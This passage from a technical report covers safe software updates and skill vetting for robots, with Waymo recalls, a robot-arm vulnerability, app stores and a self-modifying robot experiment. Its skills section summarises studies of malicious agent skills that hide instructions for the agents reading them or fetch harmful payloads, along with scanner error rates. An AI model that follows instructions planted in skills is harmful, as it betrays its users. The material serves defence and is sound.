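Simulation allows a wider range of tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, tested candidate software before starting driverless service in a new area. Waymo ran the software through a set of simulated scenarios, measured collisions and serious injuries in each, and compared the totals with criteria it had already set. It also ran the same software on a test track to see whether the results matched the simulation.

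That comparison with the track is essential, because simulators only approximate contact and friction. If the simulated robot stops in 0.8 metres and the real one needs 0.9, 100,000 simulated runs will all repeat that error. A good simulation result can justify moving on to tests with real robots, but it can't replace those tests.

### What trials on real robots can show

Suppose the hospital will approve a new motion model only if a robot running it scrapes a door frame less than once in 1,000 passes. To test this, a technician sends a robot through a doorway repeatedly. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* clean passes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 2,995.

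Completing 2,995 passes without a scrape supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, because a robot with a rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would have at most a 5% chance of doing this. At two minutes a pass, the trial takes about 100 hours. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take nearly 3 million clean passes, so nobody can establish very low injury rates through trials alone.

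If the robot scrapes the frame once, the technician can't ignore it and carry on to 2,995 passes. A trial that allows one failure needs about 4,740 passes for the same confidence, and the technician has to choose that plan before starting. Even a robot that scrapes the frame only once in 10,000 passes, which is ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing the 2,995-pass trial.

These figures are valid only if each pass is independent and resembles real use. Thousands of passes by an empty robot through one dry doorway are weak evidence of how it will behave on a wet floor, with a full load of linen, or when a child is coming the other way.

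### Testing twenty changes to find one

A maker that tests many candidate updates will sometimes approve a bad one by chance. Suppose its software agents propose twenty useless changes, each with a 5% chance of passing the test. If the tests are independent, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of candidates, so that each has only a 0.25% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of the twenty passes by luck is then just under 5%. In the doorway trial, this raises the requirement from 2,995 clean passes to 5,989 for each candidate. Such a large increase is a good reason to discard weak candidates in simulation.

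The same problem arises when developers keep revising one candidate and repeating the same test. They learn a little from each result about how to pass, even if they never see the questions. Zhou and colleagues recommend collecting fresh evidence or applying a statistical correction, and don't count results that guided development as an independent final test. A maker can set aside some scenarios and run them once, on the version it intends to release.

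### Risk that builds up over many updates

An acceptable risk for one update can become unacceptable after a hundred. Zhou and colleagues use a simple bound. If the chance of a physical safety violation in round *k* is at most δₖ, then the chance of at least one violation in *K* rounds is at most

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₖ, added up to round *K*.

At 0.1% a round, the upper bound is 5.2% after a year of weekly updates and 12.3% after 123 rounds, the length of one recent experiment with robots that changed their own software. After 1,000 rounds the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer rules anything out.

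The bound holds even if the rounds aren't independent, which is useful because each version builds on the last. But every figure in the sum must be valid for the robot as it is in that round, so an estimate based on a model that the maker replaced three versions ago doesn't qualify. A maker that tries forty motion models on real robots and releases one has exposed its test staff to all forty, so the sum must also include the risk from rejected trials, as well as from recovery and resetting.

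A maker can also set a limit on the total risk of a violation over the robot's life and divide it among the updates. If the limit is 1% and the maker expects fifty updates, it can allow 0.02% for each. If it doesn't know how many updates there will be, it could allow 0.5% for the first, 0.25% for the second, and half as much each time after that. The total never exceeds 1%, but the tenth update is allowed only about 0.001%, and hardly any test programme could demonstrate a risk that low.

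### A staged rollout for 10,000 robots

Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots in service, and its new software version contains a fault that appears at random, about once in every 500 days that a robot works. If the maker installs this version on all of them overnight, about twenty robots will show the fault on the first day.

If it begins with 100 robots, the chance that none of them shows the fault on the first day is (499/500)¹⁰⁰, or 82%. One day therefore reveals the fault with a probability of only 18%. Seven days raise this to 75%, and a 95% chance takes about 1,500 robot-days. The maker could collect them like this:

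| Stage | Robots running the new version | Days | Robot-days so far | Chance that the fault has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 100 | 1 | 100 | 18% |
| Rest of the week | 100 | 6 | 700 | 75% |
| Second group joins | 400 | 2 | 1,500 | 95% |
| Third group joins | 2,000 | 1 | 3,500 | 99.9% |
| Full release | 10,000 | | | |

The schedule delays full release by ten days, but the maker will probably find the fault while it is on 400 robots or fewer.

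The figures in the table apply only if staff notice the fault the first time it appears. If they recognise only half the cases, they need about 3,000 robot-days for a 95% chance of noticing it. A fault that looks like an ordinary problem takes even more robot-days to detect. Suppose the robots already stop unexpectedly ten times in 1,000 robot-days, and the new fault raises this to twelve. After 1,500 robot-days the maker would expect 18 stops instead of 15, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling the two rates apart reliably would take about 30,000 robot-days, or three days with the entire fleet.

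The choice of robots also matters. If the first 100 all work in new, dry warehouses, they won't reveal a fault that appears only in cold storage. The maker should include old models, difficult sites and unusual tasks, though not the sites where a failure would be most dangerous. Some faults also take time to appear. Running 1,500 robots for one day gives as many robot-days as running 100 for fifteen, but it won't reveal that a robot's memory fills up after a week.

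Rarer faults will still reach the full fleet. A fault that occurs once in 50,000 robot-days has only a 7% chance of appearing before full release, but will then occur about every five days across the fleet. Monitoring therefore has to continue after full release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes checking whether vehicles in service still meet the measures on which the company based its approval.

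Injuries and collisions are too rare to be the only measures of an update's safety. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping separate records of the action the learned policy proposed and the action the robot carried out. If a safety filter corrects the policy fifty times a day, the robot may look safe while its policy is getting worse. Before the rollout starts, the maker should also write down what will halt it, because a single odd stop is easy to dismiss after nine days without incident.

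### Waymo's cars and the school buses

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 driverless cars because they could drive past stopped school buses. Every American state requires drivers to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars would slow or stop for the bus, then set off again too soon.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The cars already had features that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As with the warehouse robot's speed and stopping zone, the fault came from the combination. With the new predictions, the existing features could treat a waiting car as being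 in the way and make it drive on.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| 22 September | First known case, found by Waymo's own monitoring |
| October | Engineers identify the fault while investigating a rise in such cases |
| 30 October | A safety committee orders a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in increments |
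| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |

Waymo attributed no collisions to the fault and 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA's *Investigation* (October 2025) put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles over those seven weeks. The fault occurred more often than that, since the first known case led to no citation, but ordinary test driving could still have missed it for a long time. Staged encounters with a school bus would have been a much quicker way to look for it.

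The fix didn't end the problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 20 citations by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported 24 by mid-January, the latest on 12 January. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The inquiry is meant to establish what caused the later cases, which could be the original fault, a different one or the fix itself.

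While engineers look for a fix, a company can also stop its vehicles from doing whatever has become dangerous. The Austin district asked Waymo not to drive in its area while children were getting on and off buses. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused.

Waymo did restrict driving after a different fault, in which cars entered construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 such cases in April and May 2026. Waymo limited freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and had new software on all its driverless cars by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo was still working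 on the software at the end of November, and the remedy until it is ready is to keep the cars off freeways.

Waymo owns all of these cars and can update or restrict them within days. A maker whose robots belong to hundreds of factories can't, so it has more reason to find faults early.

### Installing the update in a safe position

A phone can restart in someone's hand, but a humanoid that restarts while standing will probably fall, and an arm may drop what it is holding. The robot therefore has to reach a safe physical position before it installs anything:

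1. It finishes or abandons its task and puts down its load.
2. It moves somewhere it won't block a lift, a corridor or a fire exit.
3. It sits, lies down or lowers its arm, and mechanical brakes lock any joint that could drop.
4. The safety controller cuts power to the motors and confirms that nothing is moving.
5. The robot checks that it has enough battery charge, then switches to the new software.

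The safety controller should keep the motors off until the new version has passed its start-up checks. The first movements should be slow, with nobody within the robot's reach.

Two complete copies of the software protect the robot against a failed installation. A robot running from copy A can keep working while it writes the new version to copy B. It then compares the hashes and, once parked, starts from B on a trial basis. If B passes its checks, the robot marks it as good and uses it from then on. If B crashes or doesn't report in time, a separate timer restarts the robot from A. A power cut during writing does no harm because A is unchanged.

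The new software shouldn't be the only check on whether it works properly. A program with a broken camera driver may report that everything is fine because it detects no obstacles. The safety controller, or a small checking program that the update doesn't change, should determine whether the robot is allowed to move.

To keep two copies, a robot with 6 gigabytes of model weights needs room for 12, and the small controllers in its joints may have no space for a second copy. Both versions also use the same maps and calibration data, so if version B converts the map to a new format, version A may not be able to read it after a rollback. The robot should save a copy of this data before it switches versions.

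### Rollback and old security holes

A rollback has to restore a whole version manifest. If a technician at the hospital undid only the speed cap in manifest 42, because the porters found the robots too slow, the shorter stopping zone would no longer be safe.

Suppose manifest 43 closes a security hole in the wireless software and also includes a new motion model. Two days after installation, the robots start scraping walls. Going back to manifest 42 would stop the scraping but also reopen the security hole.

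A robot that can easily return to old software helps both its owner and an attacker. If three crashes in a row make it switch back to copy A, an attacker only has to crash manifest 43 three times to restore the vulnerable version. The processor can prevent this with the counter described earlier, which records the lowest version it may start. But if the robot raises the counter the first time it starts manifest 43, it can't return to copy A when the new motion model fails, and if it never raises the counter, an attacker can still restore the vulnerable version.

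A reasonable compromise is to leave the counter unchanged during a short trial period, then raise it once monitoring shows that the new version works. If attackers already know about the security hole in the old version, the robot should stay off the network while it can still return to that version.

Once the counter has gone up, the maker has to fix the fault with a newer release. It can prepare manifest 44, which combines the old motion model with the new wireless software, and the approvers can sign it under the higher number. Nobody has run this combination before, so it needs its own tests, and the robots may have to stay parked until those are done. The maker could have avoided the delay by issuing the security fix separately from the motion model.

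### What a rollback can't undo

Restoring old software doesn't mend a cracked gear or a broken wrist, or recover medicine that a robot delivered to the wrong ward. Zhou and colleagues point out that an earlier policy can't reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction.

The old version may also be unsafe because the robot has changed since it last ran. At their original top speed, the hospital's robots needed 0.825 metres to stop, well within their 1.2-metre zone. Suppose a faulty update makes them brake so often that the brakes wear, and their deceleration falls from 0.8 to 0.45 metres per second squared, so that they need 1.31 metres to stop. After the rollback, a robot would hit someone standing at the edge of the zone, even though the old version had been safe for years.

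A technician should therefore inspect the brakes, joints and sensors after a fault that could have damaged them, and repeat the calibration and a stopping test before the robot returns to work. The maker also has to decide before release which faults would be too harmful to discover in service. A staged rollout with quick rollback suits a fault that leaves a robot stuck in a corridor. If a fault could crush somebody's hand, finding it on the first of 100 robots is too late, so protection has to come from the safety controller, low speed and distance from people.

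### When waiting is the danger

In May 2026 Universal Robots disclosed a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs many of its robot arms. The flaw (public reference number CVE-2026-8153) is in the Dashboard Server, a service that accepts commands over a network. Anyone who could reach the service could run their own commands on the arm's operating system without logging in. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and urges every customer to install version 5.25.1 or newer as soon as possible.

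An attack is possible only if the Dashboard Server is switched on and the attacker can reach its network port. Universal Robots notes that company firewalls normally block direct access from the internet. But TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* points out that an infected office computer on the same network as the arm might be enough for an attack. The article adds that the patch does nothing until somebody installs it.

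In a case like this, careful testing leaves robots exposed for longer. If the maker of the 10,000 robots used its ten-day schedule for a security patch, the robots waiting their turn would spend about 96,500 robot-days unprotected. An attacker can go after every robot within reach on the same night, whereas an ordinary fault appears on one robot at a time. GCVE (2026), a public database of software flaws, includes a rating from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which judged that attacks on this flaw could be automated and that their technical impact would be total.

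The maker should still update a few robots first, but wait hours instead of days before updating the rest, and protect those in the meantime. Universal Robots recommends putting the arms behind a firewall, limiting access to trusted computers, and switching off the Dashboard Server if the factory doesn't use it. An owner who switches it off should check from another computer that the port is closed, because the company earlier reported services that kept running after the screen showed them as disabled.

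At the end of October, the security tracker OffSeq (2026) had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack or published code for doing so, but it warns that missing evidence isn't proof of safety. A factory that still hasn't updated may have avoided an attack only by luck.

Owners who updated promptly could still have left the arm open to attack. An early version of the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), gave 5.21.1 as the minimum version to install, but according to Universal Robots, every version before 5.25.1 has the flaw. GCVE's copy of the record, updated on 11 May, three days after publication, gives the right number. By then, an owner could have installed 5.21.1 over the weekend and marked the job as done. Whoever signs off an update should compare the version on the robot with the maker's current advisory, and check the advisory again a week later.

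## Vetting skills from robot app stores and shared libraries

A staged rollout depends on the maker testing its update and monitoring the robots afterwards. A skill from a robot app store may come from a hobbyist who tried it on one robot in one room and then stopped working on it. Unless the store has checked the skill thoroughly, the owner has to.

### From the developer to the robot

The best-documented of the new stores serves Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot with a moving head and antennas. Hugging Face's *Introducing the agentic robotics appstore for 10,000 Reachy Minis* (2026) reports more than 200 apps from over 150 creators, most of whom had never programmed a robot before.

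Hugging Face's *Building & Publishing Apps* describes how an app gets from a developer to a robot. The developer writes the app, or asks an AI agent to write it, and uploads it to a project page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. A tag in the project's description makes the app appear in the store. When an owner clicks Install, the robot's daemon (a program that runs constantly in the background) downloads the app and later starts it as a separate process.

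A checking tool confirms that a Reachy Mini app has the right structure and metadata, but according to Hugging Face's *Apps*, developers can skip these checks when they publish. Staff from Hugging Face and Pollen Robotics, which develops the robot, review an app only if its creator asks to join the official list. These creators should briefly explain what the app does, according to Hugging Face's *Make and publish your Reachy Mini App* (2025), which lists no criteria for the review.

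Unitree's store offers "actions", packaged motions such as dances and boxing moves for its 35-kilogram G1 humanoid. eHangzhou's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* reports that Unitree announced a test version on 13 December 2025. The store opened as UniStore in May 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem*. Developers upload actions to Unitree's cloud service, and owners use a phone app to send them to the robot.

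*Unitree Launches Public Beta of Its App Store for G1 Humanoid Robots*, by the reseller RoboStore, summarises Unitree's developer manual. The summary covers packaging, uploading and version management but doesn't mention safety review, signatures, permissions or withdrawal. When the test version appeared, TechRadar's *Now there's a robot app store because we all want our bots* said it was unclear whether Unitree would vet uploads as Apple does.

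OpenMind, a robotics software company, opened its app store in January 2026 with support for robots from ten manufacturers. Robotics & Automation News reports that the first five apps all came from OpenMind, although outside developers may also publish there. The apps are small configuration files for OM1, OpenMind's operating system. They select models, behaviours and task logic, so changing a few lines can greatly alter what a robot does.

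| | Unitree | OpenMind | Reachy Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may publish | Unitree and outside developers | OpenMind and outside developers | Anyone |
| Safety review | Unclear | Unclear | On request, for the official list |
| Signed packages | Unclear | Unclear | None described in the documentation |
| Permissions for each app | Unclear | Unclear | None described in the documentation |
| Withdrawing a bad app | Unclear | Unclear | Owner can uninstall it; no recall described |

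A buyer should ask Unitree and OpenMind for written answers on the unclear points. Hugging Face may be able to take down a Reachy Mini project page under its general rules, but this alone wouldn't delete the copies already on robots.

### Why a phone store's review isn't enough

A reviewer can learn a lot about a phone app by trying it on one phone, because it does much the same thing on every phone that supports it. A robot skill is harder to review because the effect of the robot's motion also depends on its surroundings. According to TechEBlog's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot App Store*, Unitree warns owners to stay at least 2 metres away during the "Bruce Lee" action and says that dances can make the robot unstable on uneven floors. A reviewer who tested a dance only on a flat floor could miss the risk of a fall.

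Some rough figures show how much the conditions matter:

- On a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, a wheeled robot braking as hard as its tyres allow stops from 1 metre per second in about 9 centimetres. On a greasy floor with a coefficient of 0.1, it needs 51.
- An arm holding 1 kilogram at a distance of 0.6 metres puts a load of 5.9 newton-metres on its shoulder, in addition to the arm's own weight. With 3 kilograms the load is 17.7, which could be more than the joint can hold.
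- If a shoulder turns at 2 radians per second, a hand 0.5 metres away moves at 1 metre per second. A gripper that adds 10 centimetres raises this to 1.2 and also lets the arm reach someone who used to be just out of range.

Two skills that are each safe alone can also conflict. One might leave the oven door open to let the oven cool, and another might drive the robot close to the oven. Reachy Mini avoids some conflicts by running only one app at a time and returning to its default position when an app ends, but this doesn't undo changes the first app made to the room.

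A store with 200 skills has 19,900 possible pairs. At 20 minutes each, testing them all would take more than 6,600 hours. An owner with six installed skills has only 15 pairs to test, which takes five hours, and can test them where the robot works.

### Malicious skills in software agents' libraries

There is much better evidence for software agents, such as AI coding assistants. *SkillProbe* (2026) describes their skills as packages containing a file of written instructions, plus scripts and other material. The agent reads the instructions and acts on them, so an attack can be an ordinary English sentence.

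*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports a study of skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code introduced them. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, the researchers automatically searched 31,132 skills for vulnerabilities. According to *SkillProbe*, 26.1% had at least one, and skills that included scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have one. A vulnerability may be an honest mistake rather than a sign of malice. The sample may understate the problem, because marketplaces had probably removed some of the worst skills.

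*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 98,380 skills and counted a skill as malicious only after its harmful behaviour was confirmed. It found 157 malicious skills, or about one in 630. This is probably a minimum, because the researchers could confirm only attacks they had detected. One actor was responsible for 54.1% of the observed activity.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes an automated scan of 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. Human reviewers read a sample of the flagged skills and found 82 that hid a malicious payload behind a seemingly useful function. Other flagged skills were security-testing tools, which are built to attack computers but not the person who installs them.

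These shares can change quickly. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike on an attack that spread data-stealing programs across 20% of the skills on one marketplace, ClawHub. A single publisher with many listings can also distort a count. In the 6,309 listings sampled in *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), publishers averaged 4.1 listings each on one marketplace and 1.7 on the other.

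### How much to trust a scanner's warning

In a test described in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), one scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. With a language model added, it caught fewer malicious skills and flagged 40 harmless ones. Another scanner caught only 26 of the malicious skills.

False alarms matter more when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, 16 of them malicious, which is roughly the share in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. If the first scanner performed as it did in the test, it would catch about 15 of them but also flag about 5,500 harmless skills, so only one warning in about 380 would be correct.

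Some scanners raise far fewer false alarms. In its test, the scanner in *SkillGate* (2026) flagged about 17 of 1,500 harmless files (1.13%) and caught 77% of the malicious ones. In the same imaginary marketplace, it would catch 12 malicious skills and flag about 113 harmless ones, so roughly one warning in ten would be correct. The two tests used different skills, so the results don't prove that one scanner is better by this margin.

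A person can identify many false alarms by looking at the rest of the project. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a maintained library for researchers, gives the example of a skill that uses its own access key to contact its own service, which some scanning rules flag as theft. But the library's maintainers also found that one warning from another rule was genuine, and they fixed the problem. *Context Matters* (2026), which compares five scanners on 27,111 skills, also argues for examining the surrounding code before calling a skill malicious.

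A good marketplace rating does not replace this vetting. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that one marketplace rated 81.9% of its software engineering skills "Good" for safety, 18.1% "Average" and none "Poor". The ratings came mainly from inspecting the files, without testing how the skills behaved in new situations.

Scanners have been tested less on combinations of skills than on individual skills. According to *Scan Before You Install* (2026), two public benchmarks containing thousands of skills have no cases that involve several skills together. The researchers therefore built an evaluation set of 1,325 skill combinations, 668 of them risky. Scanners also raise false alarms about combinations. A scan of the library in *Scientific Agent Skills* produced 449 warnings about groups of skills, including one that treated nearly every skill that reads data as part of a possible attack.

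These rates may not apply to robot stores, which are newer and much smaller. The scanners look for things like stolen passwords and suspicious commands, so even a perfect one could miss a skill that makes a robot's arm swing too fast.

### How a skill changes after approval

The simplest way for an approved app to change is through an update. According to Hugging Face, Reachy Mini developers publish changes by uploading them to the project page, and users update an installed app by reinstalling the latest version. An owner who approved an app in March and updates it in June gets whatever the developer has uploaded since.

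A skill can also change when its author does nothing, because most skills rely on other people's software libraries, called dependencies. If a skill requires "version 2 or newer" of a library, two robots that install it a week apart may run different code. On the wireless Reachy Mini, all the apps share one software environment, which normally holds one version of each library, so installing a second app can replace the version of a library that the first one uses.

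Finally, a skill may take instructions from the internet while it runs. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* points out that a harmless-looking skill can contain an instruction to download a malicious one. A robot skill that sends each camera image to a language model in the cloud can behave differently after the supplier changes the model. In both cases the approved skill's files stay the same, so their hashes still match the manifest.

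It isn't clear how often skills become malicious after approval. *Do Not Mention This to the User* studies skills collected at a single point in time and leaves tracking them over time to future work.

### A procedure for vetting a skill

1. Fix the version. Save a copy of the skill, all its dependencies and any instructions it downloads, and record their hashes.
2. List the permissions that the skill needs, such as the arm, the camera or internet access, and refuse the rest.
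3. Try the skill in isolation, first in simulation and then on a real robot with nobody in reach and no connection to other systems.
4. Set limits on speed and force in a part of the robot that the skill can't change.
5. Have someone other than the developer approve the exact version, for a named robot and place.
6. Rehearse removing the skill before anyone depends on it.

The second step matters because many systems give a skill far more access than it needs. Sidik and Rokach found that OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents, offered 15 tools to an agent that used only one to summarise a document. Any Reachy Mini app can read all the settings the daemon received at startup, including any passwords for other services.

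Restricting permissions doesn't stop every attack either. Sidik and Rokach built a system that removed 73% of the tools from summarising tasks, but on a benchmark of 949 attacks, it cut the success rate only from 90.3% to 88.9%. These attacks hid instructions in emails and files that the agent read, so many could succeed using tools the agent was allowed to have. Similarly, a kitchen robot with permission to move its arm can still hit someone with it.

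That is why the fourth step puts the limits outside the skill. According to Seeed Studio's *Core Concepts & Architecture*, Reachy Mini's daemon is responsible for safety checks, but Seeed Studio's *Reachy Mini Development Guide for AI Agents* describes the programming library that apps use as keeping joint angles within range. A hostile app could bypass that library and send commands directly to the daemon, so the limits are dependable only if the daemon checks them too. Joint-angle limits also don't control how fast or how hard a joint moves within its range.

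### A soup skill in a school kitchen

In this invented example, a school kitchen has a one-armed robot on a wheeled base. The cook wants to install Soup Server 2.3, a skill from an outside developer that stirs a pot and ladles soup into bowls.

A technician saves the skill and its 14 dependencies, two of which had no fixed version. She then goes through the permissions it requests:

| Requested permission | Decision | Reason |
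|---|---|---|
| Arm and gripper | Allow, within limits | The skill can't stir without them |
| Wrist camera | Allow, without saving images | The skill has to find the bowls |
| Wheels | Refuse | The robot can stay parked while it serves |
| Microphone | Refuse | The cook can start the skill with a button |
| Internet | Refuse after setup | Serving soup doesn't require it |

During the first trial, with cold water in the pot, the technician records every connection the skill attempts. The skill requests a recipe file each time it starts. This file sets the stirring speed, so the developer could change the arm's motion without releasing a new version. The technician saves the current file, adds its hash to the manifest and blocks the connection.

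The technician next checks how fast the arm can accelerate with a ladle of soup. The ladle is 8 centimetres across, and the skill fills it to 1.5 centimetres below the rim. Under steady acceleration, the soup would reach the rim at about 3.7 metres per second squared, but a sudden start can make it slosh roughly twice as high, so it could spill at about 1.8. She sets a limit of 1.5 in the arm's own controller. This limit is valid only for that fill level, because soup half a centimetre below the rim could spill at only 0.6. The safety controller also caps the arm's speed at 0.25 metres per second when anyone is within reach.

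The skill stirs thick soup with a sideways force of up to 10 newtons. A full pot weighing 8 kilograms stays put because sliding it across the hob takes about 16 newtons (with a friction coefficient of 0.2). Near the end of lunch, the pot weighs only 2 kilograms and slides at about 4 newtons. A developer who tested only with full pots would not have seen the pot slide. The technician caps the force at 10 newtons, fits a rail to hold the pot in place, and repeats the trial with an almost empty pot.

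The kitchen robot already has five skills, so the new one creates five new pairs to test, each in both orders. One of the existing skills clears away any pan that has stood untouched for ten minutes. The soup has to simmer for forty minutes, so that skill would pick up the hot pan and carry it to the sink. Neither developer has made a mistake. The technician sets the robot's main controller to block the clearing skill whenever the hob is on.

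The robot maker's safety engineer and the kitchen manager then approve the manifest, which includes the skill, its dependencies, the recipe file and the new limits. Their approval covers this robot, hob and ladle for six months. The engineer records whether the change counts as a substantial modification.

To rehearse removal, the technician stops the skill while the arm is serving and checks that it lowers the ladle safely. She then uninstalls the skill, deletes its saved data, restores the previous manifest and restarts the robot to check that nothing has come back. This last check is worth making on other robots too. According to Hugging Face, if a Reachy Mini's start-up command names an app that isn't installed, the daemon downloads it from the catalogue before the robot wakes. An owner who deleted a bad app but forgot to change that command could therefore have it reinstalled at the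 next start-up.

### Curated stores and open ones

In a curated store, one review can protect thousands of owners who lack the time or expertise to vet skills themselves. The store can also stop offering a bad version to everyone at once. But careful reviewers are expensive, and a store that takes weeks to approve each version will delay security fixes. The store's operator may also reject a useful skill for commercial reasons.

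Hugging Face argues that closed app stores have seriously limited what people may build for devices they own. Anyone can read, copy and change a Reachy Mini app, so owners can repair one after its developer loses interest. Buyers of the Moxie robot needed the same freedom when its maker closed. The argument's weakness is that somebody has to read the code. An AI agent can now write an app in an afternoon, and a volunteer may need as long to check it properly.

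The available studies don't show which kind of store is safer. Marketplaces removed all 157 malicious skills after the researchers reported them, but the removals don't show how many people had already installed them. *Beyond Maliciousness* covers two marketplaces with different publication rules, but they also differ in how concentrated their publishers are, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of the rules.

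The best choice probably depends on how badly the robot could hurt someone. An open store is reasonable for a desktop robot that turns its head, as long as its owner is careful with passwords, cameras and microphones. For a 35-kilogram humanoid, or an arm that handles hot soup, the owner should allow only skills on a short approved list. Developers could still publish freely, because the list restricts only what the robot may install. A school district with twenty kitchens could maintain one such list and share its test records, though each kitchen would still have to check that a skill works with its own hob, floor and other installed skills.

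## What happened when robots were allowed to change their own software

An owner can question the developer of a skill from an app store. In several research systems from 2026, however, software agents write the robot's skills or find a model online and install it, and the robot may be using the result a few hours later. One experiment in Singapore recorded 123 rounds of such changes in unusual detail, but the changes never achieved their main goal. Other systems improved a great deal under tighter limits on what their agents could change.

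### A robot in a simulated kitchen

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, published in September 2026 by Wang Jiaming of the National University of Singapore, describes a simulated robot with one arm on a wheeled base. Its main task, which takes about fifteen steps, was to move anything on the top shelf of a fridge to another shelf, then take mustard and mayonnaise from a counter and put them on the top shelf. Wang Jiaming later added two easier tasks, putting an object in a cabinet or a sink, and kept a fourth only for testing.

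Three software agents, all using OpenAI's GPT models, could change the robot. An orchestration agent wrote the program for each task, a proposer rewrote the skills that the program used, and a research agent found and installed outside models. Each round worked like this:

1. The robot attempted each task, usually in four different scenes.
2. An evaluator with access to the exact position of everything in the simulation judged each step and gave a short diagnosis, such as "no grasp contact".
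3. The proposer received a few groups of failures, with camera pictures, the diagnoses and the history of earlier attempts. It could try up to three changes for each problem, or ask the research agent for a model that the robot lacked.
4. Each skill change went through a series of gates, which are tests that a change must pass before it takes effect.
5. Changes that passed went live in the next round.

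The first gate replayed the recorded failure with the new code. The second ran the old and new versions on fresh scenes and on the fourth task. Later in the run, Wang Jiaming added one gate that used recorded failures the proposer had never seen and another that checked other skills the change affected.

No person approved individual changes. People could repair the evaluator, the gates, the agents' memory and the description of the robot's motors, but they weren't allowed to write a skill or a task program. Wang Jiaming uses "harness" for the parts that only people could change. This report calls them the test system, because Zhou and colleagues use "harness" for the software around a robot's learned models.

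### The search skill and the installed models

The condiments started out of the robot's sight, and the agents' instructions didn't include this. At first the robot confidently picked out similar-looking objects. The proposer tried to rank them better, which couldn't work because the right object wasn't in view.

After the second round, a person corrected the evaluator so that it reported when no camera could see the target. The proposer then requested a model that could choose where to look from without hitting anything. It found that the planner it received treated the robot's own starting position as an obstacle, and requested a repair. It built the repaired planner into a skill for looking around, and by round 16 the robot searched whenever it couldn't see its target.

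Wang Jiaming reports that these failures then disappeared, but the round-by-round record lists the same diagnosis in many later rounds, and one attempt at the sink task in the final round failed for this reason.

The research agent registered 20 different models during the run. The robot's skills used eight of them:

| What the model did | Round first registered | Calls in later attempts |
|---|---|---|
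| Chose a place to look from | 5 | 520 |
| Chose where to park the base | 14 | 185 |
| Suggested ways to grasp an object | 18 | 316 |
| Located things from a description | 19 | 1,863 |
| Planned movements of the whole body | 21 | 189 |
| Planned movements in tight spaces | 23 | 51 |
| Checked whether the arm could reach a point | 43 | 586 |
| Matched several camera views to locate things | 77 | 215 |

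The robot never called the other twelve. They had passed a check to confirm they worked, but no agent was responsible for making a skill use them. On a real robot, each would need security updates and a line in the version manifest even though the robot never used it.

### Why the condiments never reached the top shelf

The robot failed all 486 attempts at the fridge task and all 256 at the cabinet task. It succeeded in 14 of 230 attempts at the sink task, but in nine of those successes an earlier step had failed. Typically, the gripper had opened in the wrong place and the object had happened to fall into the sink.

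Meanwhile, the agents appeared productive. They made 847 proposals, of which 57 skill changes passed every gate.

One change, in round 36, was supposed to help the robot find the top shelf. It worked when it went live, but the problem returned once other changes led the robot to look at the fridge from different positions. The models available to the skill could find shelves but couldn't identify the top one, so the proposer had written geometric rules to do this, and those rules fitted the views in the recorded failures. The skill eventually grew to 3,056 lines of code with 33 adjustable thresholds. In 27 attempts to fix two recorded failures, the new code solved the same one every time and never solved the other.

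A different kind of model might have solved this. Wang Jiaming gave four recorded pictures to Qwen2.5-VL, a freely available model that handles both images and language, and it identified the top shelf correctly in all four. The proposer kept proposing repairs to the existing model until a person suggested trying this other kind. The research agent then registered several such models, but they were among the twelve that the robot never called.

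The length of the task was another obstacle. A task succeeds only if every step does, so better performance at one step matters only when the robot reaches that step and then completes the rest. For a step *j* whose chance of success rises by Δ*p*, the chance of completing the task rises by

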